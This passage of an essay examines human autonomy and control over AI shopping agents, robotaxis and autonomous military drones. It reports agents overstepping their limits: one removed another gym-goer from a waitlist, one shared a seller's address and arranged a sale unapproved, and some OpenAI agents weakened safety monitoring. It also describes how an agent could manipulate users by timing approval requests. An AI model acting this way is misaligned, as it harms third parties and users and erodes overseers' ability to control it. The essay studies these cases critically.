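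Later figures raise doubts about step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, though part of this drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

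An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for most Claude Code subscribers, instead of asking the user, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, and testers working on a practice project had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, requiring approval for every step does not guarantee that anyone reviews the steps.

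Users were less ready to approve plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code showed them. They can compare a plan with what they want more easily than they can a technical command, and they see it before the agent has done the work. If shoppers behave similarly, asking Nadia about her criteria would be a better use of her attention than repeatedly asking her permission to open web pages.

### What the user asked for and what he authorised

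In 2026 an Australian man asked his AI agent, an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. According to his account in The Indian Express, the agent got around the gym's booking rules, reserved places weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had not told it to use any means necessary.

The agent did what he had literally asked, since removing someone from the list moves everyone behind them up. A friend would have understood that he meant something like asking the gym about cancellations. He had let the agent choose how to do the task and assumed that the usual limits would apply. He could not have authorised the removal himself, because the list belonged to the gym. The other gym-goer, who had delegated nothing, lost a place.

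The gap can also appear in a task that the user has every right to hand over. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Matt J. Robb let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace advertisement for a keyboard. Robb says that, without his approval, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his location and arranged an evening pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" although Robb was not available. Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages, and Robb's screenshots don't show why it failed to ask. It may have treated the pickup as part of handling the advertisement.

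OpenAI has published accounts of broadly similar incidents. In two of them, ABC News reported in October 2026, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Asking for permission more often might not close this gap, since people may approve requests out of habit. Developers are also trying to make agents ask less. OpenAI, quoted by PYMNTS, describes the latest Dots as "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". That is convenient when the permission clearly covers the next step, such as reordering the same cat food. But the agent has to interpret what its user has already permitted, and in the gym case it got this wrong.

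Clearer instructions help only with problems the user can foresee. Nadia might think to tell her agent not to give out her address before she has paid, but hardly anyone would think to add "and don't remove other people from the waiting list". Developers therefore have to build in the limits that a considerate person would respect without being told.

### How an agent can change what its user wants

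If an agent misunderstands an instruction, its user still wants the same thing and can object. Over time, an agent may also influence what its user wants. One way is through adaptive preferences, which are preferences people adjust to fit the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them.

Suppose Nadia buys two grey jumpers one winter. Her agent infers that she likes grey and shows her mostly grey clothes in the spring. She picks the best of them, and the agent counts her choice as further evidence. After two years she thinks of herself as someone who wears grey, although neither she nor the agent ever compared grey with green. In 2013 Adomavicius and colleagues found that an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how highly people rated videos, which gives some experimental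 support for the first part of this process. But a changed rating does not establish a lasting change in taste.

It matters whether Nadia can stop the agent from relying on what it has stored about her. Someone who has stopped drinking might not want her agent to plan dinners around what she ordered last year. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that people can ask a Dot not to use certain information, but they cannot delete individual memories without deleting the whole Dot.

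Philosophers disagree about whether adapting one's preferences always reduces autonomy. Nadia may simply have discovered that grey suits her. Christman would ask whether she would have resisted the process if she had seen it. An agent could make that easier to judge by sometimes showing her things outside its usual selection and telling her so.

Manipulation is a more serious threat to authenticity. Susser and colleagues define it as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An agent with access to a user's messages and purchases could find many such weaknesses. It might learn that the user spends most freely late at night after an argument, and hold back an offer until then.

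This can happen without anyone intending it. YouTube once measured the success of its recommendation algorithm by how long people stayed on the site, and the algorithm learned to lead viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. If a developer rewarded an agent for completed purchases, the agent could learn to ask for approval at times when its user tends to agree. This is a risk of such a reward, not a finding about Muse or Dots. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, although Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* notes that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see.

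### How an agent can help people act on their own aims

The same knowledge of a person's habits can help her do things she already wants to do. Many people mean to dispute a bill or look for a cheaper contract but never find the time. According to Infobae, a Dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and search for another tariff. If the agent is right about the price and the quality of the service, a user who accepts the cheaper tariff gives up nothing she would recognise as a loss.

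According to The Indian Express, Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, and his co-authors argued in 2021 that delegating to AI can feel empowering when it helps people accomplish their goals, but like being replaced when it reduces their sense of control. The same task could have either effect. An agent that plans a holiday may relieve a tired parent of a chore but take away another person's favourite part of the trip.

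People with disabilities may gain the most. A blind man's sister may do his shopping because his supermarket's website doesn't work with the software that reads pages aloud to him. With an agent, he can compare brands himself, change his mind at midnight and buy his sister a birthday present without her knowing. He still depends on help, but he has more options and more privacy. If a shop blocks agents, he may lose his only way of using it alone, whereas Nadia would lose only a convenience. Yang and colleagues used no demographic data, so their study can't measure how many people use agents this way.

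### Should AI advise and leave the action to people?

An article in IPS Journal argues that the technology industry should build AI that advises people rather than acts for them. It holds that people learn, discover things and gain a sense of purpose by making decisions and thinking about the results. Under its proposal, AI would supply better information, and human motives would still determine what happens. The article also expects autonomous agents to eliminate more jobs.

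Its most distinctive argument is about bargaining. Suppose a bakery can sell its bread to only one chain of cafés. A human buyer for the chain could demand the lowest price the bakery can survive on, but most people lack the nerve or worry about their reputation. An AI agent trained never to compromise would have neither restraint, and the bakery might have to give in. If the bakery used the same kind of agent, both agents might refuse to yield, and the businesses would lose a deal that would have benefited them both. If the AI were only an adviser, a person could reject its harsh recommendation.

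This argument depends on how developers train agents and what users tell them to do. The café chain could instruct its agent to accept any fair price, just as it could order a human buyer to be ruthless. Early agents were not tough negotiators either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes a 2025 trial in which an agent ran a small shop for a month and customers easily talked it into unwarranted discounts. Later models may be tougher, and a company that profits from toughness has a reason to make them so. But keeping a human in charge would only partly solve that problem, because a buyer who wants to seem immovable can still blame the software's advice.

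A second reply is that advice doesn't keep people in control as reliably as the article assumes. People often adopt a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. If an adviser shows Nadia only one washing machine, it has made nearly all the choices an agent would have made, and she only has to type in her card number. Anthropic's experiment shows that a person's approval can also be a weaker safeguard than an automated check, at least for dangerous computer commands.

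Advice also does little to help someone who knows what they want but has difficulty acting on it. The blind shopper may know which coffee he wants, and the owner of the television may know that a refund is worth having. Research cited by The Indian Express suggests that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate decision-making autonomy, because agents with too little seem less useful and agents with too much reduce people's sense of freedom.

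The argument about learning is stronger, because some tasks are worth doing for what the person gains by doing them. Help with course exercises was the most common task in the Comet study and appeared in 9.4 per cent of all requests. The data don't show whether the agent explained the exercises or completed them. A student who hands over a whole exercise gives up the practice it was meant to provide. She would give up the same practice if an adviser told her the answer and she typed it in herself.

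## Do self-driving vehicles make people more or less free?

A driverless taxi acts for its passenger much as a shopping agent acts for a buyer, working out how to reach the destination she names. But the passenger rides inside it, and it shares the road with people who never agreed to rely on it. Waymo, the leading American service, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to El Comercio's *California prohíbe los robotaxis de Waymo en sus autopistas* (2026). Whether those rides make people freer depends on who they are and how they travelled before.

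### The SAE levels

The car industry classifies self-driving technology with six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. Each level specifies how the work of driving is divided between a car and a person.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest and supervises |
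| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, classes Waymo's cars as Level 4 and products such as Ford's BlueCruise as Level 2. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist. A higher level doesn't mean better driving. A Level 4 shuttle might only circle an airport car park at walking pace, while a Level 2 car can cover hundreds of miles of motorway as long as its driver keeps watching.

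In *J3016* (2018), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, SAE International aims to avoid or define ambiguous terms. It advises against "autonomous" for two reasons. First, roboticists used the word for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, so applying it to every automated car obscures whether the car relies on outside help. Second, autonomy in law also means self-government, and a car that follows algorithms and its user's commands does not govern itself. Nicols, explaining the standard in the organisation's magazine, SAE Update (2022), attributed the word's popularity to casual use by people who don't work on automation.

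### The British definition

British legislators kept the word "autonomously" and defined it in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Control here means control of the vehicle's motion, so it doesn't matter who chose the destination.

This definition depends on what people are doing rather than on what the car can do. If an employee watches a car's cameras from an office with her finger on a brake button, the car is not travelling autonomously. It starts travelling autonomously if she goes to lunch and nobody replaces her, even though its software hasn't changed. The Act has a separate test for whether the car travels safely.

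The Act also creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who is in position to take control of the car but isn't controlling it. This person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. A Level 3 car could therefore travel autonomously in the British sense with a person behind the wheel, as long as she is free to look away from the road. These provisions were not yet in force when the law firm SHMA wrote *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

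### Who decides what in a robotaxi

Suppose Elena, who gave up driving after an epileptic seizure, takes a Waymo to a clinic in Los Angeles. She chooses the destination and when to leave, while the driving system selects the lanes, the speed and the gaps in traffic. If a situation is ambiguous, the system can send a question to a remote assistance agent, a staff member who sees information from the car on a screen.

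According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote agents do not monitor cars continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do tasks such as checking whether anybody is in a car and suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that the system resolves most of its requests for help before an agent answers. A specialist team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training.

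People at the scene sometimes take full control of a self-driving vehicle. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a Waymo, switched off the driving system while in contact with the company, and drove the car into a nearby garage. The episode took less than three minutes.

"Advice" can understate what remote staff do. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed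 the bus, and there was no crash.

As a safeguard, Waymo's driving system can refuse an agent's unsafe suggestion. This should work when the car's sensors pick up something the agent missed, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It works less well when the car sends a question because the system can't classify what is in front of it. The system then has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. In Austin, the agent seems to have been in control in practice, even though the system had the formal power to refuse.

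*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Under the British definition it would not, because answering an occasional question isn't monitoring, but it would count against the cars' self-sufficiency, which SAE worried the word "autonomy" would obscure. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure because so many resolve themselves. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed a car's driving plan, which would avoid that problem, but Waymo did not provide that figure.

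### The California freeway restriction

Waymo decides which roads its cars may use, and the state can overrule it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them starting 11 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply.

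Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It recalled about 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a second recall in November, after 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from closures. Waymo said the November incidents in construction zones caused no injuries or collisions.

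A passenger has little power when this happens, because there is no driver to shout at as there would be in an ordinary taxi. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes how Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone and sped up, with police chasing it. Slade thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

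The ban reduces that risk, but it also affects passengers like Elena, who had no say in it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways could change the routes, length and cost of rides. If Elena's clinic is on the far side of Los Angeles, she can still choose to go there, but the trip may take much longer. The road workers have the strongest claim to the restriction because they never chose to share a construction site with a driverless car.

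### Fossa's two kinds of autonomy

In 2020, fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission published recommendations on the ethics of driverless vehicles. They made personal autonomy one of eight guiding principles. They wrote that vehicles should protect and promote people's "capacity to decide about their movements" and, more generally, to pursue their own idea of a good life. The principle supports several recommendations, including those on protecting privacy, giving users more choice and making the systems easier to understand.

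Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, argues that this principle contains two conflicting demands. One is control over driving decisions, meaning how the car gets to its destination. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility.

Many driving decisions express values. A driver decides how much room to give a cyclist, whether to let a pedestrian cross, and whether to avoid a road for privacy. If software makes these choices, then designers or manufacturers have in effect made them for her, and Fossa thinks they have no right or special competence to do so. He doubts that letting users set preferences in advance would be enough. He concludes that the demand for control favours conditional automation (Level 3), in which the person and the system share control. The demand for mobility instead favours full automation, because people who can't drive can't take over from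 the car, and passengers can't sleep if they may have to take over.

The conflict is weaker than it looks, because Level 3 gives people less control than Fossa suggests. The car does all the driving until it requests help, so its user has no more say over how much space it gives the cyclist than a Waymo passenger. Level 2 leaves the driver more say, but Volvo's test drivers often failed to use it when it mattered. To keep control over driving, people need a steering wheel and permission to use it. A privately owned Level 4 car could offer both, so its owner could drive to work and sleep on the way home.

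Some of these decisions were also never the driver's alone to make. The space between a car and a bicycle matters most to the cyclist, so perhaps a public rule should set it rather than the preferences of whoever is in the car. Fossa's argument is stronger for choices that mainly affect the traveller, such as the route.

### Mobility, time and safety

Elena didn't control the driving on the bus, in a taxi or in her sister's car, so she gives up no control over the driving by taking a Waymo. It lets her travel at midnight without asking anyone for a favour. She gains little if human taxis are cheap and quick to arrive, and a passenger who needs someone to fold her wheelchair may be better off with a driver.

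Tom, who drives 50 minutes each way to an office, faces the opposite trade-off. He would give up driving and get back more than eight hours a week. Fossa adds that people who can use their travel time are freer to choose where they live.

Fewer crashes also make people freer, since a serious injury can limit a person's options more than routing software does. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were also in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

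Waymo produced these figures itself from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. It raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The IIHS researchers independently reached a similar result. They examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall figure is based on only 64 crashes, and results varied widely by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage,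 because companies don't have to disclose it.

Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, and that Waymo's cars mostly drove on slower streets. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do, but it doesn't establish that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so its record does not contradict California's decision to ban the cars there.

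### Tracking, dependence and the right to drive

A passenger who orders a ride through an app gives the company a record of where she went and when. Waymo's remote staff can also check whether anyone is in the car. People who drive themselves leave traces too, through phones and number-plate cameras, but they can leave the phone at home and take back roads. A woman who is secretly seeing a divorce lawyer may value that privacy more than the time a self-driving car would save her.

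Elena also depends on Waymo's cars being available. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, and that its cars in San Francisco shut down during a power cut. Passengers could still call a human driver on those days. If cheap robotaxis had put human drivers out of business, passengers would have had no alternative, even though robotaxis had at first given them more options.

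Tom worries that governments might one day restrict manual driving to prevent injuries. Fossa discusses a milder restriction, a speed control that a driver can't override even in an emergency. The current crash figures would not justify a general ban, partly because they compare Waymo with all drivers, including the most dangerous ones. Devices that stop drunk people from starting their cars would keep some of those drivers off the road while still letting Tom drive manually.

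### The vehicle or the destination?

For most journeys, control of the destination matters more than steering. It determines whether a person can keep a job, see a doctor or visit a friend, while steering is usually just a means of getting there. Few train passengers feel less free because someone else is driving. But Tom also drives into the mountains on Sundays because he enjoys the bends, and a self-driving car would spoil the trip even if it reached the same café.

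Robotaxi passengers do not fully control their destination either, because the company decides where the service runs. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless Waymo rides. If Elena moved to a small town in the desert, she would depend on her sister as much as before, while Tom could still drive there himself.

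## How much human control remains over autonomous military drones?

The crew of a military drone can leave the flying to software and lose little authority if they still choose what to attack, much as a robotaxi passenger still chooses where to go. Some drones may now be able to choose targets themselves.

Suppose a crew wants to destroy a fuel truck that supplies enemy artillery 15 kilometres away. The attack involves five functions, and engineers can automate some of them and leave the rest to people:

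- flight: keeping the drone level and correcting for wind
- navigation: finding the way to the area, by satellite signals or by comparing the ground with stored images
- target recognition: telling that a shape in the camera picture is a truck
- target selection: settling on this truck as the thing to attack
- engagement: carrying out the attack

Target recognition is easy to confuse with target selection. Software that draws a box around every truck on the crew's screen has only recognised the trucks. If the drone dives at one before anyone has picked it, the software has also selected a target.

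### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive that binds the American armed forces, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

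The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. ICRC (2026) adds that the user therefore can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

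A landmine fits the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon because it explodes when anyone steps on it. The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to mines. Neither definition covers a drone that only navigates by itself or one that homes in on a target a person has already chosen.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, so the drones search the area for individual tanks.

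By the Red Cross's definition, the swarm is an autonomous weapon, because nobody picks the individual tanks it attacks and anything with the right profile could trigger a strike. Under the Pentagon's definition, it may be only semi-autonomous, because a commander selected that particular formation. But if the drones can't tell those tanks from others parked nearby, they are in effect targeting a type of vehicle, which does not count as a specific target group under the directive.

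The US armed forces need approval from three senior officials before they develop most autonomous weapons, and again before they field them. They don't need this approval for semi-autonomous weapons or for some supervised systems, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the requirement when the military need is urgent.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording on human judgment was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or request input from the operator if it can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander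 intended. A drone that has lost its radio link can't request input, so it would have to break off.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many diplomats prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no agreed definition. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made it more precise by setting out two conditions for such control. They based these on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

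Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have acted differently. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

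Suppose an operator selects a fuel truck on her screen when her drone is 600 metres from it. The drone locks on, and then a jammer cuts the radio link. At 30 metres a second, the drone will take 20 seconds to reach the truck, and nobody can call it back during that time.

The drone is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person selected the target. It may still fail the tracking condition. If the truck pulled up beside a school bus during those 20 seconds, the operator would want to abort, but a drone that only follows the truck's outline would continue its attack. Tracking concerns what the system would do, so such a drone fails the condition even if no bus appears. A drone that broke off when it detected other vehicles near the target would do better. The outline-following drone would also do better if crews were allowed to launch it only where there is no civilian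 traffic.

Tracing depends on what people knew beforehand. If the operator has trained with the drone and knows that it continues when the link fails, the outcome traces back to her. If the manufacturer told her that it turns back, the outcome may instead trace back to someone at the manufacturer.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee either condition. As Battaglia explains, someone can be present and able to influence some parts of a system but not the most important ones. Suppose another army keeps its radio link open and has an operator approve every strike. The software shows him a close-up labelled "enemy vehicle" and gives him five seconds to decide. He can't see what is next to the truck, so he would approve the strike whether or not the bus was there, and the system fails the tracking condition.

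The operator also doesn't know what else the software mistakes for a truck. His commander doesn't know either, because the unit received the software only last week. The engineers know its error rate in open country but don't know that anyone is using it in a city. Nobody in the chain has the understanding that tracing requires. A wider picture and more time would help the operator, although automation bias could still lead him to approve a bad strike.

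Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy enemy warships in a stretch of sea that she has checked for civilian shipping. Nobody approves the individual attack, but she has studied the test results and knows which ships the drone confuses. She limits the mission to two hours, and the drone ditches itself if it can't confirm a target. She dealt with most of the reasons against an attack before the launch, and she knows she will have to answer for the result. Her drone might satisfy both conditions without anyone in the loop, but it would fail the tracking condition if a ship's crew tried to surrender and the drone couldn't recognise this.

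Other accounts are stricter. In one that Battaglia describes, Amoroso and Tamburrini also require that a person be able to step in when a weapon malfunctions, and that decisions about people's lives stay with people. The warship drone fails the first requirement and probably the second. The accounts differ on whether control before an attack can replace control during it. This is more plausible at sea than in a town, where the situation can change within seconds.

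### What drones do in current wars

Drones cause a large share of casualties in several current wars. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that they cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) cites UN figures that attribute 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. These figures cover all drones, including those a pilot steers remotely throughout the flight. Alabama Public Radio says people are still in control for now, though only remotely.

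In 2025 the ICRC found that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians were present. A person supervised almost all of these weapons and could intervene. Mines were the main exception. The ICRC also found that armies were moving towards more mobile weapons and a wider range of targets.

Just Security compiles public information about several drones. The last column of the table separates documented facts from claims by manufacturers or enemies.

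| Drone | What it can do without an operator | Human role | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Adjust course after losing the link, prioritise targets and detonate on impact | Operators selected the final target groups on screen | The attack on Russian airfields is documented, but not what the software did in each strike |
| Russian V2U, 2025 | Reportedly find, select and attack targets | Reportedly none after launch | Ukrainian intelligence, an enemy source, calls it autonomous |
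| Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya | Possibly attack convoys and retreating fighters with no data link | Disputed | A 2021 UN report described this possible use; the manufacturer, STM, says that a person carries out its precision strikes |
| American Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Pursue a selected target after losing the link | Operator flew it until the final dive | The capability is better established than how often crews relied on it |
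| American Altius 600 and 700 | Recognise and track targets, and coordinate with other drones | Operator makes the final decision to attack | The chief executive of the manufacturer, Anduril, said so in 2023 |
| Israeli Harpy, since the early 1990s | Detect and destroy enemy radars | Arguably none after launch | The capability is well established |

There is good evidence that some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, but much weaker evidence that drones have chosen people to kill. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts. Even if they have, a drone that can select its own target may not have done so in a particular strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes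 that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

Anduril has marketed the Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", who can stop it, but its chief executive described an operator who must approve each attack. If both descriptions are accurate, the company and its customers choose whether to require approval. An army under pressure from jamming could then drop that requirement without buying a different drone.

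Software can also influence a strike long before anyone launches a weapon. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a Korean news report, cites The Washington Post's finding that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, because the time available for each depends on the number of reviewers. Fifty officers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, while five would have had about seven.

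The Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that only lists targets. Under that definition, a person who fires an ordinary missile at a building chosen solely by software has not used an autonomous weapon. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, was referring to this wider use of AI when he warned that it was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". According to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, he said that AI shortens the time between finding and striking a target and lets forces attack far more targets each day.

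### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that it would be unethical to give up weapons that could save lives. In Battaglia's summary, Arkin expects autonomous systems to keep soldiers out of danger and aim more precisely. They don't get tired or frightened, and he thinks programmers could make them follow the laws of war more consistently than people do.

His point about fear is also an argument for restraint. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that doesn't slow down, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can have it hold fire until someone in the car shows a weapon.

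Critics reply that machines can't make the distinctions that the laws of war require. Recognising a rifle is much easier than telling whether the shepherd carrying it is a fighter. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no sensor measures that. Better software may weaken the objection about identifying fighters. A commander can also make some of these judgements before launch, or use the weapon only where they are rarely needed.

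Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose crews hit the wrong target in 4 of every 100 strikes and autonomous drones do so in 2. If an army makes 1,000 strikes either way, switching to drones cuts the mistakes from 40 to 20. But if the drones are so cheap and quick that the army makes 3,000 strikes, the mistakes rise to 60. To support his argument, Arkin needs evidence about how armies would use these weapons as well as how accurate they are.

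### The objection to machines deciding on killing

Many opponents would object even if the machines were more accurate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told Alabama Public Radio that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Battaglia similarly argues that a decision to kill requires someone who can grasp what a human life is worth and answer for taking it. On this view, a machine can do neither, so it treats its victim as an object in a calculation, which violates human dignity.

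A defender of Arkin could point out that a gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the life of each soldier in it, and that few people think his shells violate dignity in a way that a rifle bullet doesn't. The Red Cross itself says that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack, so it may seem odd to claim that the machine decides.

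How much control a person keeps over a drone depends on what that person decided. A gunner who fires at a trench has chosen that target at that moment. Someone who releases a drone to attack "armed men" over the next six hours has decided that it may kill people who fit a description, but nobody has decided to kill the particular man it finds. This is why the objection to autonomous weapons applies most clearly to those that select people by profile, and hardly at all to a system that shoots down missiles. It also explains why the Red Cross is more troubled by mines than by shells.

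If Arkin were right about accuracy and the number of strikes stayed the same, a ban would mean more civilian deaths. Those who make the dignity objection, that killing by machine is wrong in itself, have to accept those deaths, and a villager near the front might reasonably prefer the safer weapon. Opponents can also rely on the philosopher Robert Sparrow's separate argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a weapon does.

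### The UN decision of November 2026

Most governments want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

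On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and activists accused Russia of obstruction.

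The draft had already become weaker. Segye Ilbo, again citing The Washington Post and its anonymous sources, reports that American and Russian diplomats rewrote it during about 15 hours of closed talks in September. They removed a requirement that AI weapons operate predictably and reliably, and a requirement that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack. Losing the review requirement matters less if the final rules require real understanding and enough time, because a review alone could amount to a five-second click. Losing the predictability requirement may matter more, because a commander who can't predict what her weapon will do can't exercise control before the launch either.

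Anews reports that the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. These rules would still allow missile defences, and perhaps the drone that hunts warships.

### The Pentagon's new command and its dispute with Anthropic

The United States plans to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

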